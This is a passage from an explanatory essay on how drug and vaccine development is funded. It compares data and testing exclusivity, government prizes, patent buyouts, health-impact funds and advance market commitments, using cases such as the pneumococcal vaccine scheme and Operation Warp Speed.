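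Syed would base the length of protection on the size of the medical advance, which doesn't affect the current five-year and three-year periods. The FDA already gives priority review to drugs that may offer a significant improvement, and Syed would use that rating to decide which drugs get a longer period. Just over half of the new molecules approved between 1990 and 2023 had only a standard rating, so the change would make a large difference. A drug that finished within about two years of the first of its kind would still get the longer period, since its maker had probably been competing to be first, not copying.

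Companies would also have to let others see their trial data once exclusivity ended. At present generic companies can rely on the results after that date but cannot read them.

Syed does not say how long the periods should be. He is wary of basing them on the protection that existing drugs get, because that assumes the present system is about right. Congress took a similar approach for biologics. Economists sponsored by originator companies argued for 12 to 14 years, those sponsored by generic companies argued for five, and the Federal Trade Commission could not choose between them. The law set the period at 12 years. Syed would start from the current periods and correct their most obvious faults. That is a sensible way to reform the system, but investors need to know how long the exclusivity will last before they decide whether to pay for an eight-year trial programme.

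The length of the exclusivity period also determines which companies would choose it over their patents. A company might have a patent that would last 14 years if it survived, but that a court might strike down after eight. If the drug earned $200 million a year in profit, the company would do better with a guaranteed 12 years of exclusivity if it thought the chance of losing the patent was above about 27%. If the offer were only nine years, that chance would have to be above about 79%. Only companies with weak patents would switch, so a long period could increase total protection, while a short one would leave most of the patent system in place. Syed expects more companies to switch if patents lose some of their advantages, including the automatic 30-month delay and settlements in which the originator pays a generic company to stay out of the market.

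A yes-or-no rating also puts a lot of money at stake in a single decision. If standard drugs got five years and priority drugs nine, a priority rating would be worth $394 million to the company in the example. The FDA assigns the rating before it finishes reviewing the drug, often with no direct comparison against existing treatments. Companies would lobby and litigate over it as they now do over patents. A sliding scale, closer to what Durvasula and Ouellette suggest, would lower the stakes of each decision, and the FDA could adjust the period as better evidence came in. But each adjustment would reduce the certainty that makes exclusivity attractive to investors.

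### How similar is too similar?

A rival can get around data exclusivity by running its own trials on a slightly different molecule, which AI makes easy to design. The rival also benefits because the first company has already shown that the mechanism works in people. If that knowledge raised the chance of passing phase 2 from 36% to 70% and changed nothing else, trial spending per approved drug would fall from $965 million to about $710 million. The FDA's draft rules would lower spending further by letting the rival cite the first drug's trials as supporting evidence.

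This is far more than the $2 million or so that a generic company spends, so near-copies will not push prices down to the cost of production. But they could still prevent the originator from recovering its $1 billion. If a near-copy arrives three years after launch and takes half of the $200 million annual profit, twelve years of exclusivity are worth $930 million instead of $1.36 billion.

Syed proposes testing exclusivity, under which the FDA would bar others from testing "the same or a highly similar product" once a company started human trials. Investors would then have some of the assurance during trials that patents give them now.

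How well testing exclusivity works depends almost entirely on how "highly similar" is defined. Deutetrabenazine, which the FDA approved in 2017 for a movement disorder, is an older drug with six hydrogen atoms replaced by deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The body breaks it down more slowly, so patients can take it less often. The FDA treated it as a new drug and gave it its own five years of exclusivity. If testing exclusivity followed the same definition, competitors could use software to design a way around it within hours.

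A broad definition has worse consequences. If "highly similar" had covered every pill that works as Sotyktu does, its maker, Bristol Myers Squibb, could have prevented Nimbus from testing zasocitinib. Patients would have lost both the better drug and the chance of lower prices from competition.

A definition based on chemical structure would be clearer, but designers could use any published measure of similarity to work out exactly how different their molecule has to be. The FDA could keep some discretion and judge whether a change was likely to matter to patients, but at the start of trials it would be guessing, since the evidence that zasocitinib is better came from phase 3.

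Under the Orphan Drug Act, a company can break another's seven-year exclusivity by showing that its version of the drug is clinically superior. Avonex, a form of interferon beta for multiple sclerosis, reached the American market in 1996 during the exclusivity of a similar drug, Betaseron, because unlike Betaseron it did not kill patches of skin where patients injected it. Avonex then had its own exclusivity. The makers of a third version, Rebif, tested it against Avonex in 677 patients. Over 24 weeks, 75% of patients on Rebif had no relapse, compared with 63% on Avonex. The FDA approved Rebif on that basis in 2002.

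If this rule applied more widely, anyone could test a similar molecule, but the FDA would approve it during the first drug's exclusivity only if it proved better. Zasocitinib would probably have met that standard. Companies would have a reason to run the head-to-head trials that doctors want and seldom get. But a rival could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug that turned out equally good and then have to wait years to sell it, so fewer companies would try. Patients would also keep volunteering for trials of near-copies, which is part of the waste that Syed wants to prevent.

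### Holding the right and waiting

Under Syed's plan, the protected years begin at approval, however long the trials take. This removes the bias against drugs that need long trials, but it also gives companies less reason to hurry than a patent does, because a patent keeps running during delays. In the example, a year's delay costs a company with nine years of exclusivity about 9% of the drug's value, because the money comes later. A company whose patent expires on a fixed date, 12 years after the planned launch, would lose about 13%, because it also loses a year of sales.

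For a company with nothing else to sell, 9% is still a good reason to go ahead with the trial. A holder that already sells a drug for the same disease is more dangerous. If a new competitor would take $100 million a year from its sales, blocking that competitor for a few years could be worth more than the cost of starting a trial. Companies do block competitors. The economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated that in 5% to 7% of the drug-company acquisitions they studied, the buyer's aim was to shut down a competing project.

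Hoarding these rights would at least cost more than hoarding patents. Durvasula and Ouellette cite an estimate that a small company pays about $60,000 to obtain and maintain an American patent. Before starting human trials, a company must pay for animal tests and a supply of the drug, which cost roughly $11 million per candidate according to the earlier breakdown of DiMasi's figures. An AI company could afford to patent hundreds of untested molecules, but it could not afford to put them all into phase 1 trials.

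A company might, however, rush its first acceptable molecule into human trials to claim exclusivity before a rival did. If a better version of the drug was six months behind, the rule would block that version, even though it was more likely to pass phase 2.

Deadlines would help reduce delays. The FDA already receives yearly progress reports on trials, and it could end a company's testing exclusivity if the company missed deadlines for enrolling patients or starting the next phase. It could grant extensions for safety problems or slow recruitment, and let a company that ran out of money sell its exclusivity to one that could fund the trial. Companies already selling a competing drug could face a stricter rule. A determined company could still run a trial slowly and badly while meeting each deadline, and the FDA, which is short of reviewers, would have to detect this.

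## Prizes for drugs that improve health

A prize lets a government reward the company that develops a drug while patients buy the drug for little more than it costs to make. Other companies can sell copies from the first day, because the developer's income no longer depends on the price. But someone has to judge what the drug is worth, which buyers do under patents and exclusivity periods.

The hypothetical pill in the first section earned its maker $250 million a year under exclusivity. A yearly prize of the same size would leave the company equally well off. With the price at $1, buyers would value their 100 million pills at $500 million more than the pills cost to make, which is $375 million more than buyers gained under exclusivity. After taxpayers paid for the prize, the country would be $125 million a year better off.

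### What the government has to know

An official who knew those figures could set the prize easily, but companies usually know more about a drug's market than officials do. Wright (1983) modeled this gap in *The Economics of Invention Incentives* and found that prizes beat patents if the government's information is good enough.

*Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* (Shavell and van Ypersele, 1998; final version 2001) extends the comparison with a model in which the company knows the demand for its drug before it invests. The government knows only which levels of demand are possible and how likely each one is. Patent profits are always lower than the drug's value to society, so companies do too little research, but more valuable drugs earn more. A single prize can match the average value of a drug, but it overpays for some and underpays for others.

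Suppose a company is equally likely to be working on a modest drug or an important one.

| | Modest drug | Important drug |
|---|---|---|
| Value to society if sold at cost | $200 million | $800 million |
| Company's profit with a patent | $100 million | $400 million |
| Compulsory prize, set at the average value | $500 million | $500 million |
| Free choice between a patent and a $200 million prize | takes the prize | keeps the patent |

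The compulsory prize would tempt the company to spend far more than $200 million searching for a drug worth only that much. If the prize is optional, the company can take it for the modest drug, which then sells at cost, and keep its patent on the important one. Shavell and van Ypersele prove that, in their model, a well-chosen optional prize is always better than patents alone, however little the government knows. The model leaves out the economic harm from raising taxes, although they argue that an income tax usually does less harm than a very high price on one product.

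An optional prize has the weakness that the most valuable drugs stay under patent. John Hyatt invented celluloid in the nineteenth century to win a billiard-ball maker's prize for a substitute for ivory. He kept the patent instead because he saw that the material had many other uses (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003, *Procuring Knowledge*).

Governments can learn more by waiting. Shavell and van Ypersele suggest basing the reward on sales, because after seeing several years of sales, officials may know as much as the company did when it decided to invest. For the invented pill, the right reward would be $5 per pill sold. But the company could then buy its own pills for $1 each and collect $5, so the government would have to check that sales were real. Sales figures also don't show whether patients got better.

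### Buying the patent at auction

In 1839, the French government bought the patent on the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, and let anyone use the process. It paid the inventor, Louis Daguerre, and his partner pensions totalling 10,000 francs a year. Within months, Daguerre's manual was available in a dozen languages. In *Patent Buyouts*, Kremer (1998) proposed that governments do the same with drug patents and use an auction to find the price.

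Rival companies would submit sealed bids for the patent. The government would use the bids to estimate the patent's value and offer the owner a multiple of it, which the owner could refuse. Kremer favours paying at least double, because he estimates that inventions are worth at least twice as much to society as to their owners. The government would release most of the patents it bought for anyone to use, but it would sell a few, chosen at random, to the highest bidder.

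Suppose four companies think a patent would earn them $1.5 billion, $1.4 billion, $1.2 billion and $0.9 billion, and bid those amounts. Kremer suggests basing the price on the third-highest bid, $1.2 billion. The government pays the owner twice that, or $2.4 billion. Nine times out of ten, it then puts the patent in the public domain. Otherwise, the top bidder gets the patent and pays the second-highest bid, $1.4 billion.

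If the government released every patent, bidders would never have to pay, so their bids wouldn't have to reflect what the patent was worth to them. A company could bid $5 billion as a favour to the owner, or zero to hurt a competitor. The chance of a real sale gives companies a reason to bid what they think the patent is worth. If the third company bids $5 billion, it may have to pay $1.5 billion for a patent worth $1.2 billion to it. If the top company bids too little, it may miss a patent it could have bought for less than it was worth.

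The patent owner could still bribe a company to bid falsely. The third company's false bid has an expected cost of $30 million, given the one-in-ten chance of a sale. But it raises the third-highest bid to $1.4 billion and earns the owner another $400 million, so the owner could easily afford to compensate the company. Kremer proposes defences including prosecution, a ban on owners buying patents back, and a right for the government to make a suspicious bidder pay what it bid. He also suggests capping the price using drug sales and an official estimate of the value of each dose, but that brings back some of the official judgement the auction was meant to avoid.

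Paying double also helps when owners know more than bidders. Suppose bidders know only that a patent is worth between $1 billion and $3 billion. If the owner received just the bid, it would sell only when the patent was worth less, so bidders would lower their bids to $1 billion to avoid overpaying. If the price is doubled, a $2 billion bid leads to a $4 billion offer. The owner would accept that even if the patent were worth $3 billion, so bidders can safely bid the average value.

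If Takeda sold the patent on zasocitinib and copies became cheap, the competing drug Sotyktu would lose much of its market while still under patent. Companies would foresee this and have less reason to develop the first drug of a kind. Kremer would let Sotyktu's owner enter its patent in the same draw, so that the government either released both or sold both.

A more basic problem for AI-designed drugs is that there must be a patent to auction. If a molecule were too obvious to patent, the government would have to auction a period of exclusivity instead.

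### Two funds for medicines

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a much more radical change in the *Medical Innovation Prize Act of 2007*, and introduced new versions in 2011, 2013 and 2017. His bills would end exclusive rights to sell any drug in the United States. Companies could also no longer stop rivals from relying on their trial data, according to ProPublica's *Medical Innovation Prize Fund Act* (2013).

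A public fund would pay developers instead. KEI (2011), a campaign group that supports the idea, describes a fund equal to 0.55% of American GDP, then more than $80 billion a year, with contributions from every public and private health insurer. It expected cheaper drugs to save more than $250 billion a year. According to BillTrack50's *Medical Innovation Prize Fund Act* (2017), a board of trustees would pay the first company to win approval for a drug, owners of patents on manufacturing processes, and people who had openly shared research that contributed to the drug.

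The fund would be large enough to support a research industry. With GDP at about $30 trillion, it would now receive roughly $165 billion a year, or $3.3 billion for each of about 50 new drugs. After inflation, that is about the same as DiMasi's capitalised cost of $2.6 billion in 2013 prices. But the scheme is compulsory, so a company whose drug the trustees undervalued could not rely on a patent instead. The scheme would also be hard to reconcile with the TRIPS agreement.

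Congress passed none of these bills. LegiScan's *US SB495* (2017) shows that the last one died in committee with Sanders as its only sponsor. Interest has since shifted to the smaller step of studying prizes. KEI (2026) lists two bills in the current Congress that include such a study by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge and the economist Aidan Hollis led the design of a voluntary alternative, the Health Impact Fund. A company that joined would sell its drug at a low price and receive a share of a fixed yearly pool of money, proportional to the drug's measured effect on health. The usual measure is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health.

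Suppose the pool holds $6 billion and the drugs in the scheme together add 20 million QALYs in a year. A drug that adds 1 million QALYs receives a twentieth of the pool, or $300 million. Ten years of these payments would be worth $1.84 billion at launch to investors who want a 10% return, enough to cover the $1 billion trial programme in the last section's example.

The payment depends on how much other drugs improve health. If the total rises to 30 million QALYs, the same drug gets $200 million. If few companies join and the total is only 10 million, it gets $600 million, which should attract more companies.

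In this example, the fund pays $300 per QALY. Most studies value a year of life at $75,000 or more in the United States, so a company with well-insured patients would not join. If clearing someone's psoriasis added a tenth of a QALY a year, zasocitinib would earn $30 per patient per year. The fund would mainly attract drugs for people who cannot pay high prices, and other drugs would still depend on patents.

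The Health Impact Fund is still a proposal. Its supporters want to start with a five-year pilot costing $60 million to $200 million, in which companies would compete to get more health benefit from existing products in poorer countries (Health Impact Fund, 2021). The pilot would test whether anyone can measure health gains well enough to pay for them, but not whether the promise of a reward persuades companies to run new trials, because the products would already exist.

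### What prizes have achieved

No known prize has replaced sales revenue for a full drug development programme. The evidence on prizes comes from other inventions, usually with much smaller rewards.

The most careful historical study of prizes is *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), which examines the Royal Agricultural Society of England's awards for farm machinery from 1839 to 1939. The society tested inventions against each other at annual shows and gave the winners medals and money. An organiser might offer prizes in fields where inventors were already making progress, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were. The researchers could largely rule this out because the society chose its prize categories by strict rotation for part of the period.

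Prizes drew many more entries and raised the quality of patents at the time. An early draft of *Inducement prizes and innovation* ruled out that inventors had just switched from other work, but the published version attributes part of the increase to such switching. Medals were particularly effective, perhaps because they showed farmers which machine to buy. If so, the prizes worked by increasing sales rather than replacing them. Building and testing a machine also cost far less than a drug trial does.

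In 2014, the British innovation foundation Nesta launched the Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance, with a fund of £10 million. The prize was for a quick, easy test to tell doctors whether a patient had a bacterial infection and which antibiotic would work. It attracted 250 teams from 40 countries, according to the Science Museum Group's *Trophy given to Sysmex Astrego AB, Winner of the Longitude Prize*.

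Sysmex Astrego, a Swedish company, won £8 million in June 2024 with a test for urinary tract infections. The test detects bacteria in 15 minutes and identifies a suitable antibiotic in 45, compared with the usual wait of two to three days, according to *From 3 days to 45 minutes* (2024), a statement from the prize's organiser, Challenge Works. The team came from Uppsala University, where it had been studying how bacteria work. Founder Johan Elf told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the prize criteria had guided the test's design.

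That is reasonable evidence that a prize can turn scientists towards a practical problem. But the prize took ten years to produce a winner, and the winning test covers only one common kind of infection. In 2019, five years after the prize began, a progress review called the lack of progress on rapid tests "a failing", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. Clinics also may not use a winning product, a concern that LSE's *Innovation by design* raises about a later Longitude Prize for dementia technology.

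Fixed targets can also exclude useful inventions. National Geographic reported that an early aim for the antibiotic test was a result within 30 minutes, and a strict 30-minute rule could have excluded the eventual winner. Kremer criticises a $1 million Rockefeller Foundation prize for a gonorrhoea and chlamydia test for the same reason. The rules required 99% accuracy and a manufacturing cost below 25 cents, so a slightly less accurate test that was much cheaper and faster would have won nothing. A payment based on health gain avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on meeting a fixed target.

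Most prizes do not try to replace patents. *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* (Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, 2011) lists 66 recent prizes, most of them outside medicine. It gives ownership terms for 21, and in 17 of those the winner kept the rights to the invention, usually with a duty to license it. The 66 prizes together offered about $233 million, roughly the cost of an average phase 3 programme.

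### Judging the benefit

Health gain is hard to measure, even with good trial data. Researchers need to know how many people took the drug, whether they took it properly and what would have happened without it. In a fixed pool, a mistake about one drug also changes what other companies are paid. If officials credited the drug in the example with 1.5 million QALYs instead of 1 million, its payment would rise from $300 million to about $439 million. The other companies would lose the difference, so they would at least have a strong reason to check the drug's figures.

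The payment depends as much on the choice of comparison as on the data. Zasocitinib cleared the skin of more than twice as many patients as Sotyktu did. If the formula compared each drug with no treatment, the fund would pay Takeda for nearly all the patients whose skin zasocitinib cleared. If it compared each drug with the best existing one, the fund would pay only for the improvement over that drug. The second rule pays very little for near-copies, but it requires a fair trial against a rival, and the payment can change whenever a new drug arrives.

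Spulber (2014), in *Prices versus Prizes*, objects that market prices carry information that guides inventors, and that a government prize would lose it. This objection is serious for most products but weaker for drugs, because patients seldom pay the full price and many health systems already assess a drug's benefit before buying it. Colchicine's price, for example, rose mostly because competitors were removed. A formula based on health gain could be quite inaccurate and still be a better guide to value than such a price.

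Companies and patient groups would also lobby over the formula. Makers of painkillers would want it to give more weight to pain, and makers of cancer drugs more weight to survival. Kremer replies that outsiders can scrutinise a published value per dose more easily than scattered research grants. He also thinks history shows governments are more likely to underpay inventors than overpay them. But his historical examples involve governments dealing with one or two inventors. A permanent fund worth over $100 billion a year would face a well-organised industry, as Congress did when it gave biologics 12 years of exclusivity.

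### Trusting the payer

A company that has spent $1 billion on trials cannot get the money back if the government then decides not to pay the prize. In 1802, South Carolina agreed to buy the rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton from its seeds, for $50,000. A year later the state stopped paying, sued to recover what it had already paid and had Whitney arrested. The legislature reversed the decision in 1804.

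Even a moderate risk of default makes a prize much less attractive. Ten yearly payments of $300 million are worth $1.84 billion at launch. If there were a 10% chance each year that the government would permanently stop paying, they would be worth only $1.17 billion.

Maurer and Scotchmer argue that a prize is credible only if a court can verify something about the invention's merits, or if the sponsor has a reputation to protect. A government could also put the money in an independent trust before trials begin and give the company exclusivity if payments stop. Advance market commitments and subscription payments need binding promises too.

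Small companies have a further problem: they must pay for trials years before they can win a prize. Because most candidates fail, DiMasi's figures imply that a prize has to be more than eight times the average trial spending per candidate for a company to break even, before investors earn any return. Investors could finance a small company in exchange for part of its future prize, as they now do for part of its future sales, but only if they trust the fund to pay.

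Brennan and colleagues conclude that the sponsor should pay more of the costs in advance when research is very risky. A drug fund might pay $100 million to each company whose candidate passed phase 2. At DiMasi's success rates, the fund would spend about $180 million per approved drug, including $80 million on drugs that later failed. The payments would help small companies reach phase 3, but they would reward early signs of benefit that often turn out to be wrong.

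### When molecules are cheap

If AI makes discovery nearly free, a prize for designing a molecule would mostly pay for work that companies would do anyway. Suppose a fund paid $10 million for every molecule that entered human trials. At DiMasi's success rate, it would pay about $85 million for each approved drug, and someone else would still have to fund $965 million of trial spending. Because the fund would pay the same for weak and strong candidates, it would also encourage companies to test molecules they might otherwise discard.

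A prize for proven benefit pays for testing, which remains expensive, and pays nothing for molecules that fail. Companies bear the cost of testing those molecules, so they have a reason to use AI to choose their best candidate. A government could also offer a prize for a laboratory test or model that reliably predicts which drugs will help patients, since few companies would fund such a tool alone.

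Cheap discovery would still affect how large the prizes should be. Free design would cut the capitalised cost of a drug by about a third if trials stayed the same, so a prize based on costs could fall by that much. Maurer and Scotchmer warn that a reward well above cost attracts too many competitors. If the pool is fixed, however, payments could become too small as the total health gain grows. If AI doubled the health gain from registered drugs to 40 million QALYs, the drug in the example would get $150 million a year. Ten years of those payments would be worth about $920 million at launch, which is less than the drug's trials cost, so the pool would have to grow.

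Prizes are most clearly useful for drugs that patents and exclusivity cannot reward well. A prize fund could have rewarded URL Pharma's colchicine trial without the price rise, and it could also reward a trial of an unpatentable AI-designed molecule. But if anyone may test that molecule and only the first company to win approval gets paid, as under the Sanders bills, several companies might run the same trial and compete for the same patients. Syed's testing exclusivity could prevent this if the fund granted it to one company for the length of the trials and let other companies copy the drug as soon as it was approved.

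## Advance purchase commitments for vaccines

A company that has already paid for a vaccine's trials and factory is in a weak position to bargain. If a single buyer purchases for most poor countries, it can offer little more than the cost of production, and the company will accept because a small margin is better than leaving the factory idle. A company that expects this builds a smaller factory, or none. Economists call this the hold-up problem. An advance market commitment tries to solve it by setting the payment terms before the company spends its money.

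### How bargaining shrinks a factory

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, modelled a company that sells to a donor acting for a poor country. Once the factory exists, the two sides split the gains from trade. The company pays the whole cost of any extra capacity but keeps only part of the gain, so it stops building when

value of the last dose to the donor = production cost + (capacity cost ÷ company's share of the gains).

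In an invented example, each dose costs $1 to make, and the capacity to make it costs another $1. The donor values the first dose each year at $5, and the value falls by $1 with every further 50 million doses. Capacity is worth building until the last dose is worth $2, at 150 million doses a year. A company that gets half of each dose's value above the $1 cost of making it stops when the last dose is worth $3, at 100 million doses. A company that gets a quarter builds nothing, because it would need every dose to be worth at least $5 and only the first one is.

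A bonus on each dose does not necessarily encourage a company to build more capacity. A $1.5 billion fund that adds $3.50 to the price of each dose would cover about 429 million doses. A sole supplier would collect all the money in under nine years if it made 50 million doses a year, or in a little over four if it made 100 million. If the unspent money earns interest, both streams of payments are worth the same, so the company gets no more value from the fund by building the bigger factory.

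The donor can fix this by tying each company's share of the fund to how much it promises to supply. Kremer and colleagues show that a contract that pays only if the company delivers a set quantity works even better. But the donor needs to know the company's costs to set the right quantity and payment, and companies rarely reveal them.

### The pneumococcal commitment

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes severe pneumonia. It was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, launched the scheme in 2009. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) review its first decade in *Advance Market Commitments*. They are not neutral judges, because they sat on the expert group that helped design the scheme.

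Each company promised to supply a certain number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it received a share of the fund, based on a target of 200 million doses a year. The fund paid an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses, so the company earned $7 a dose at first and $3.50 or less afterwards.

In March 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the target, which entitled each company to $225 million, according to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*. The money covered the bonus on 64 million doses, or about two years of full supply. Over ten years, each company could sell 300 million doses for up to $1.275 billion, an average of $4.25 a dose. By 2019, American public buyers were paying $137 a dose.

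Later contracts brought the totals to these levels by 2020:

| Company | Doses promised a year | Share of the fund | Price without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 93 million | $697.5 million | $3.50, falling to $2.90 |
| GSK | 72 million | $540 million | $3.50, falling to $3.05 |
| Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $75 million | $2.00 |

The companies still carried much of the risk that countries would not order. The standard contracts guaranteed purchases of only 20% of the contracted doses in the first year, falling to 10% in the third. In 2013 Pfizer agreed to lower its price to $3.30 from the following year, after Gavi guaranteed payment for 80% of the contracted doses for three years. A buyer can therefore get a lower price by taking on more of the risk that demand falls short.

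### What the fund changed

Supply to the eligible countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017, according to the final evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). By 2018 nearly half of the children in those countries were getting the full course. Kremer and colleagues put the number of lives saved at 700,000. They cite an estimate that, at the initial prices, the vaccine added a year of healthy life for every $83 spent, which is very cheap.

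These figures show that the vaccine was worth buying, but Gavi had decided to offer it before the commitment existed. Gavi also added $1.18 billion to the $851 million that the commitment's fund had paid out by March 2015, according to Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015).

Kremer and colleagues estimated the effect of the commitment itself by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi supported both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had a commitment. Its coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than the rotavirus vaccine's did. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer children would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

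The difference is large, but it comes from comparing just two vaccines. Governments may have moved faster against pneumococcus because it killed so many children. Gavi's final evaluation found that few national decision-makers knew much about the commitment, and that demand could plausibly have been high without it. The evaluators still thought the commitment had probably sped up adoption, partly by increasing supply.

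The evidence on factories is more direct. Boston Consulting Group concluded that GSK and Pfizer had both expanded production for Gavi's countries in response to the scheme, although they had already planned some of the expansion. The final evaluation put their combined investment at about $500 million, and their share of the fund was almost two and a half times that amount.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objects in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that 82% of the fund went to these two companies and that Gavi set the price without knowing their costs. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of the companies would probably have taken part for less, but reply that underpaying is the more dangerous mistake, because children go without the vaccine if the companies refuse.

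They calculated when it would have been worth offering $2 instead of $3.50, which depends on what else the donors could have bought with the savings. If another year of healthy life would have cost $1,638 elsewhere, the lower offer was worth making only if the chance of refusal was below 1.5%. If it would have cost $150, the donors could have accepted a 25% chance. The $150 figure seems more appropriate, since the pneumococcal vaccine cost less than that per healthy year and Gavi buys other cheap vaccines.

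### Little effect on research

The commitment did not make the first two vaccines available any sooner. Both were already in late development when the donors chose the disease, and they arrived when their makers had expected. A manufacturer's representative told Pharmaceutical Executive that a commitment might "make us rethink our manufacturing decisions", but the magazine did not expect it to speed up trials.

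When the Serum Institute signed its contract, Gavi (2020) announced that the scheme had "achieved everything it set out to do". A year later, the scheme's own final evaluation found no evidence that it had accelerated research on new vaccines, one of its formal aims. The scheme did encourage Pfizer and GSK to develop four-dose vials, which lowered the cost per dose and helped them expand supply.

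### Saving money for a third company

Gavi wanted a third manufacturer to bring prices down, so UNICEF, which handled the purchasing, held back part of the fund. UNICEF's first contracts covered 60 million doses a year, against a target of 200 million. Between 2012 and 2014 there were shortages of up to 29 million doses. MSF reports that the shortages delayed the vaccine in 23 countries, and that an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it.

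MSF blames forecasts that were too low. But UNICEF had deliberately ordered less than its forecasts called for, and Boston Consulting Group concluded that GSK and Pfizer had expanded less aggressively as a result. The third company, the Serum Institute, arrived in 2020, five years later than planned. It had faced technical problems even though it also received grants.

The Serum Institute's first contract is priced 90 cents a dose below Pfizer's lowest price, which saves about $9 million a year. That is a small gain for years of shortages. Kremer and colleagues expect the larger benefit to come from competition in other countries, and in Gavi's countries after the scheme ends. Even so, a donor that wants as many doses as possible immediately should not hold back contracts to leave room for a company that may be years late.

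### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020, the American government launched Operation Warp Speed to get Covid-19 vaccines to the public within months. It paid for trials, factories and doses at the same time, so companies could start large-scale production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. By mid-August it had committed about $11 billion to six projects.

| Company | Early commitments | Result in the United States |
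|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | $2.0 billion, for doses only | Authorised December 2020 |
| Moderna | $2.5 billion | Authorised December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1.5 billion | Authorised February 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | Authorised July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Up to $1.2 billion | Never authorised |
| Sanofi and GSK | Up to $2.1 billion | Never authorised |

Pfizer's contract was the closest to a pure purchase commitment. The government promised about $2 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised or licensed the vaccine, and kept an option to buy more. Kremer and colleagues note that the contract resembled the stricter one in their model because it paid for a set quantity. Pfizer could afford to run its own trials, but Moderna had never sold a product and might not have been able to fund its trials in time with only a promise of future sales.

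The programme produced two vaccines in seven months, but buying doses in advance did not ensure that factories would run well or that clinics would be ready. The programme missed its goal of 300 million doses by January 2021. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December 2020, but about 3 million had received a dose by then. In early 2021, contamination at a Baltimore factory ruined about 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

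The plan allowed for some wasted money because funding several candidates made at least one success more likely. If each candidate has a one-in-three chance of working, and the chances are independent, six candidates give a 91% chance of at least one success. The actual chance was probably lower, because all six vaccines targeted the same viral protein and could have failed together.

A pandemic buyer can justify this expense because delay costs so much. Suppose an outbreak costs a country $50 billion a month, and a $1 billion factory would bring a vaccine four months sooner if the vaccine works. With a one-in-three chance of success, building early has an expected benefit of about $67 billion. Few other drugs offer a government a comparable return. Pneumococcus was also killing people on a huge scale, but mostly in countries with little money to spend.

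The speed also had causes besides money. Scientists already knew from work on related viruses which protein to target. Infection was so common that trials with tens of thousands of volunteers could show a benefit within months. A government could spend just as much on an Alzheimer's drug and still have to wait years to see whether patients declined more slowly.

Poorer countries fared much worse. Gavi helped set up COVAX, an international scheme whose advance market commitment was meant to buy Covid-19 vaccines for them. The commitment was of limited use because rich countries had already ordered much of the early supply, and India stopped exports from the Serum Institute, a main supplier, in spring 2021. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of that year but passed 1 billion only in January 2022.

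### Vaccines that do not exist yet

Kremer and the economist Rachel Glennerster originally proposed these commitments in 2004 for diseases such as malaria, where researchers still had most of the work to do. A commitment at that stage has to pay for research as well as a factory, and investors have to wait much longer for the money. To an investor who wants 10% a year, $1.5 billion in 12 years is worth $478 million today. If a candidate vaccine has a one-in-ten chance of success, that promise justifies spending at most about $48 million on it now. Boston Consulting Group concluded that early-stage, technically difficult vaccines probably need grants and other support too.

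The long wait also makes it harder for companies to trust the promise. If the donor got unspent money back, it would bargain the price down as before. The money therefore has to sit in a separate fund, as with a prize. In the pneumococcal scheme, the World Bank backed the donors' pledges with its own balance sheet. According to the final evaluation, this was necessary at the start but expensive by the end, when Gavi had become large enough to be trusted on its own.

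Locking up the money creates another problem, because nobody can describe a good vaccine precisely 12 years in advance. A company might meet the written specification with a product that hardly helps anyone. Suppose a useful vaccine would cost $800 million to develop and bring in $300 million from ordinary sales plus $600 million from the fund, for a profit of $100 million. A useless vaccine that met the specification at almost no cost would earn a profit of almost $600 million from the fund alone. The donor might agree to buy the useless vaccine, since that would release money the donor could not otherwise use.

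Kremer and colleagues would give the final decision to the countries receiving the vaccine by charging them a small fee for each dose. A country would not pay even 20 cents for a useless vaccine, so a company would earn nothing from one and would have a reason to develop a vaccine that works. The fee also protects donors from paying for a vaccine that is no longer needed, for example because scientists have wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

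When a vaccine is already known to work, the same fee can do harm. The pneumococcal scheme charged countries 20 cents a dose. Kremer and colleagues calculate that dropping the fee would have been worthwhile if it had raised vaccinations by 5%, even if the money could have bought healthy years elsewhere for $150 each. India did not start using the vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states. Full use in India could have raised vaccinations by 53%, so dropping the fee would have been worthwhile even if it had only a modest chance of persuading India to join earlier.

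Donors also have to decide whether to reserve money for later vaccines. The World Health Organization recommended the first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, in 2021 and a second, R21, in 2023, at less than half the price. A fund that paid only the first company would have given R21's developers nothing. But if the first company sees an even chance that a rival will take half of a $2 billion fund, it can expect only $1.5 billion on average. Donors would have to raise the fund to about $2.7 billion to bring the company's expected payment back to $2 billion.

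The original proposal prioritized getting a first vaccine over encouraging competition. The winner would accept a low long-term price and penalties for interrupting supply, and donors could offer a new commitment for a better vaccine later. This approach makes sense when no vaccine exists, provided a court can enforce the price and penalties for many years. If a court can't, paying more to attract a second company may be the safer choice.

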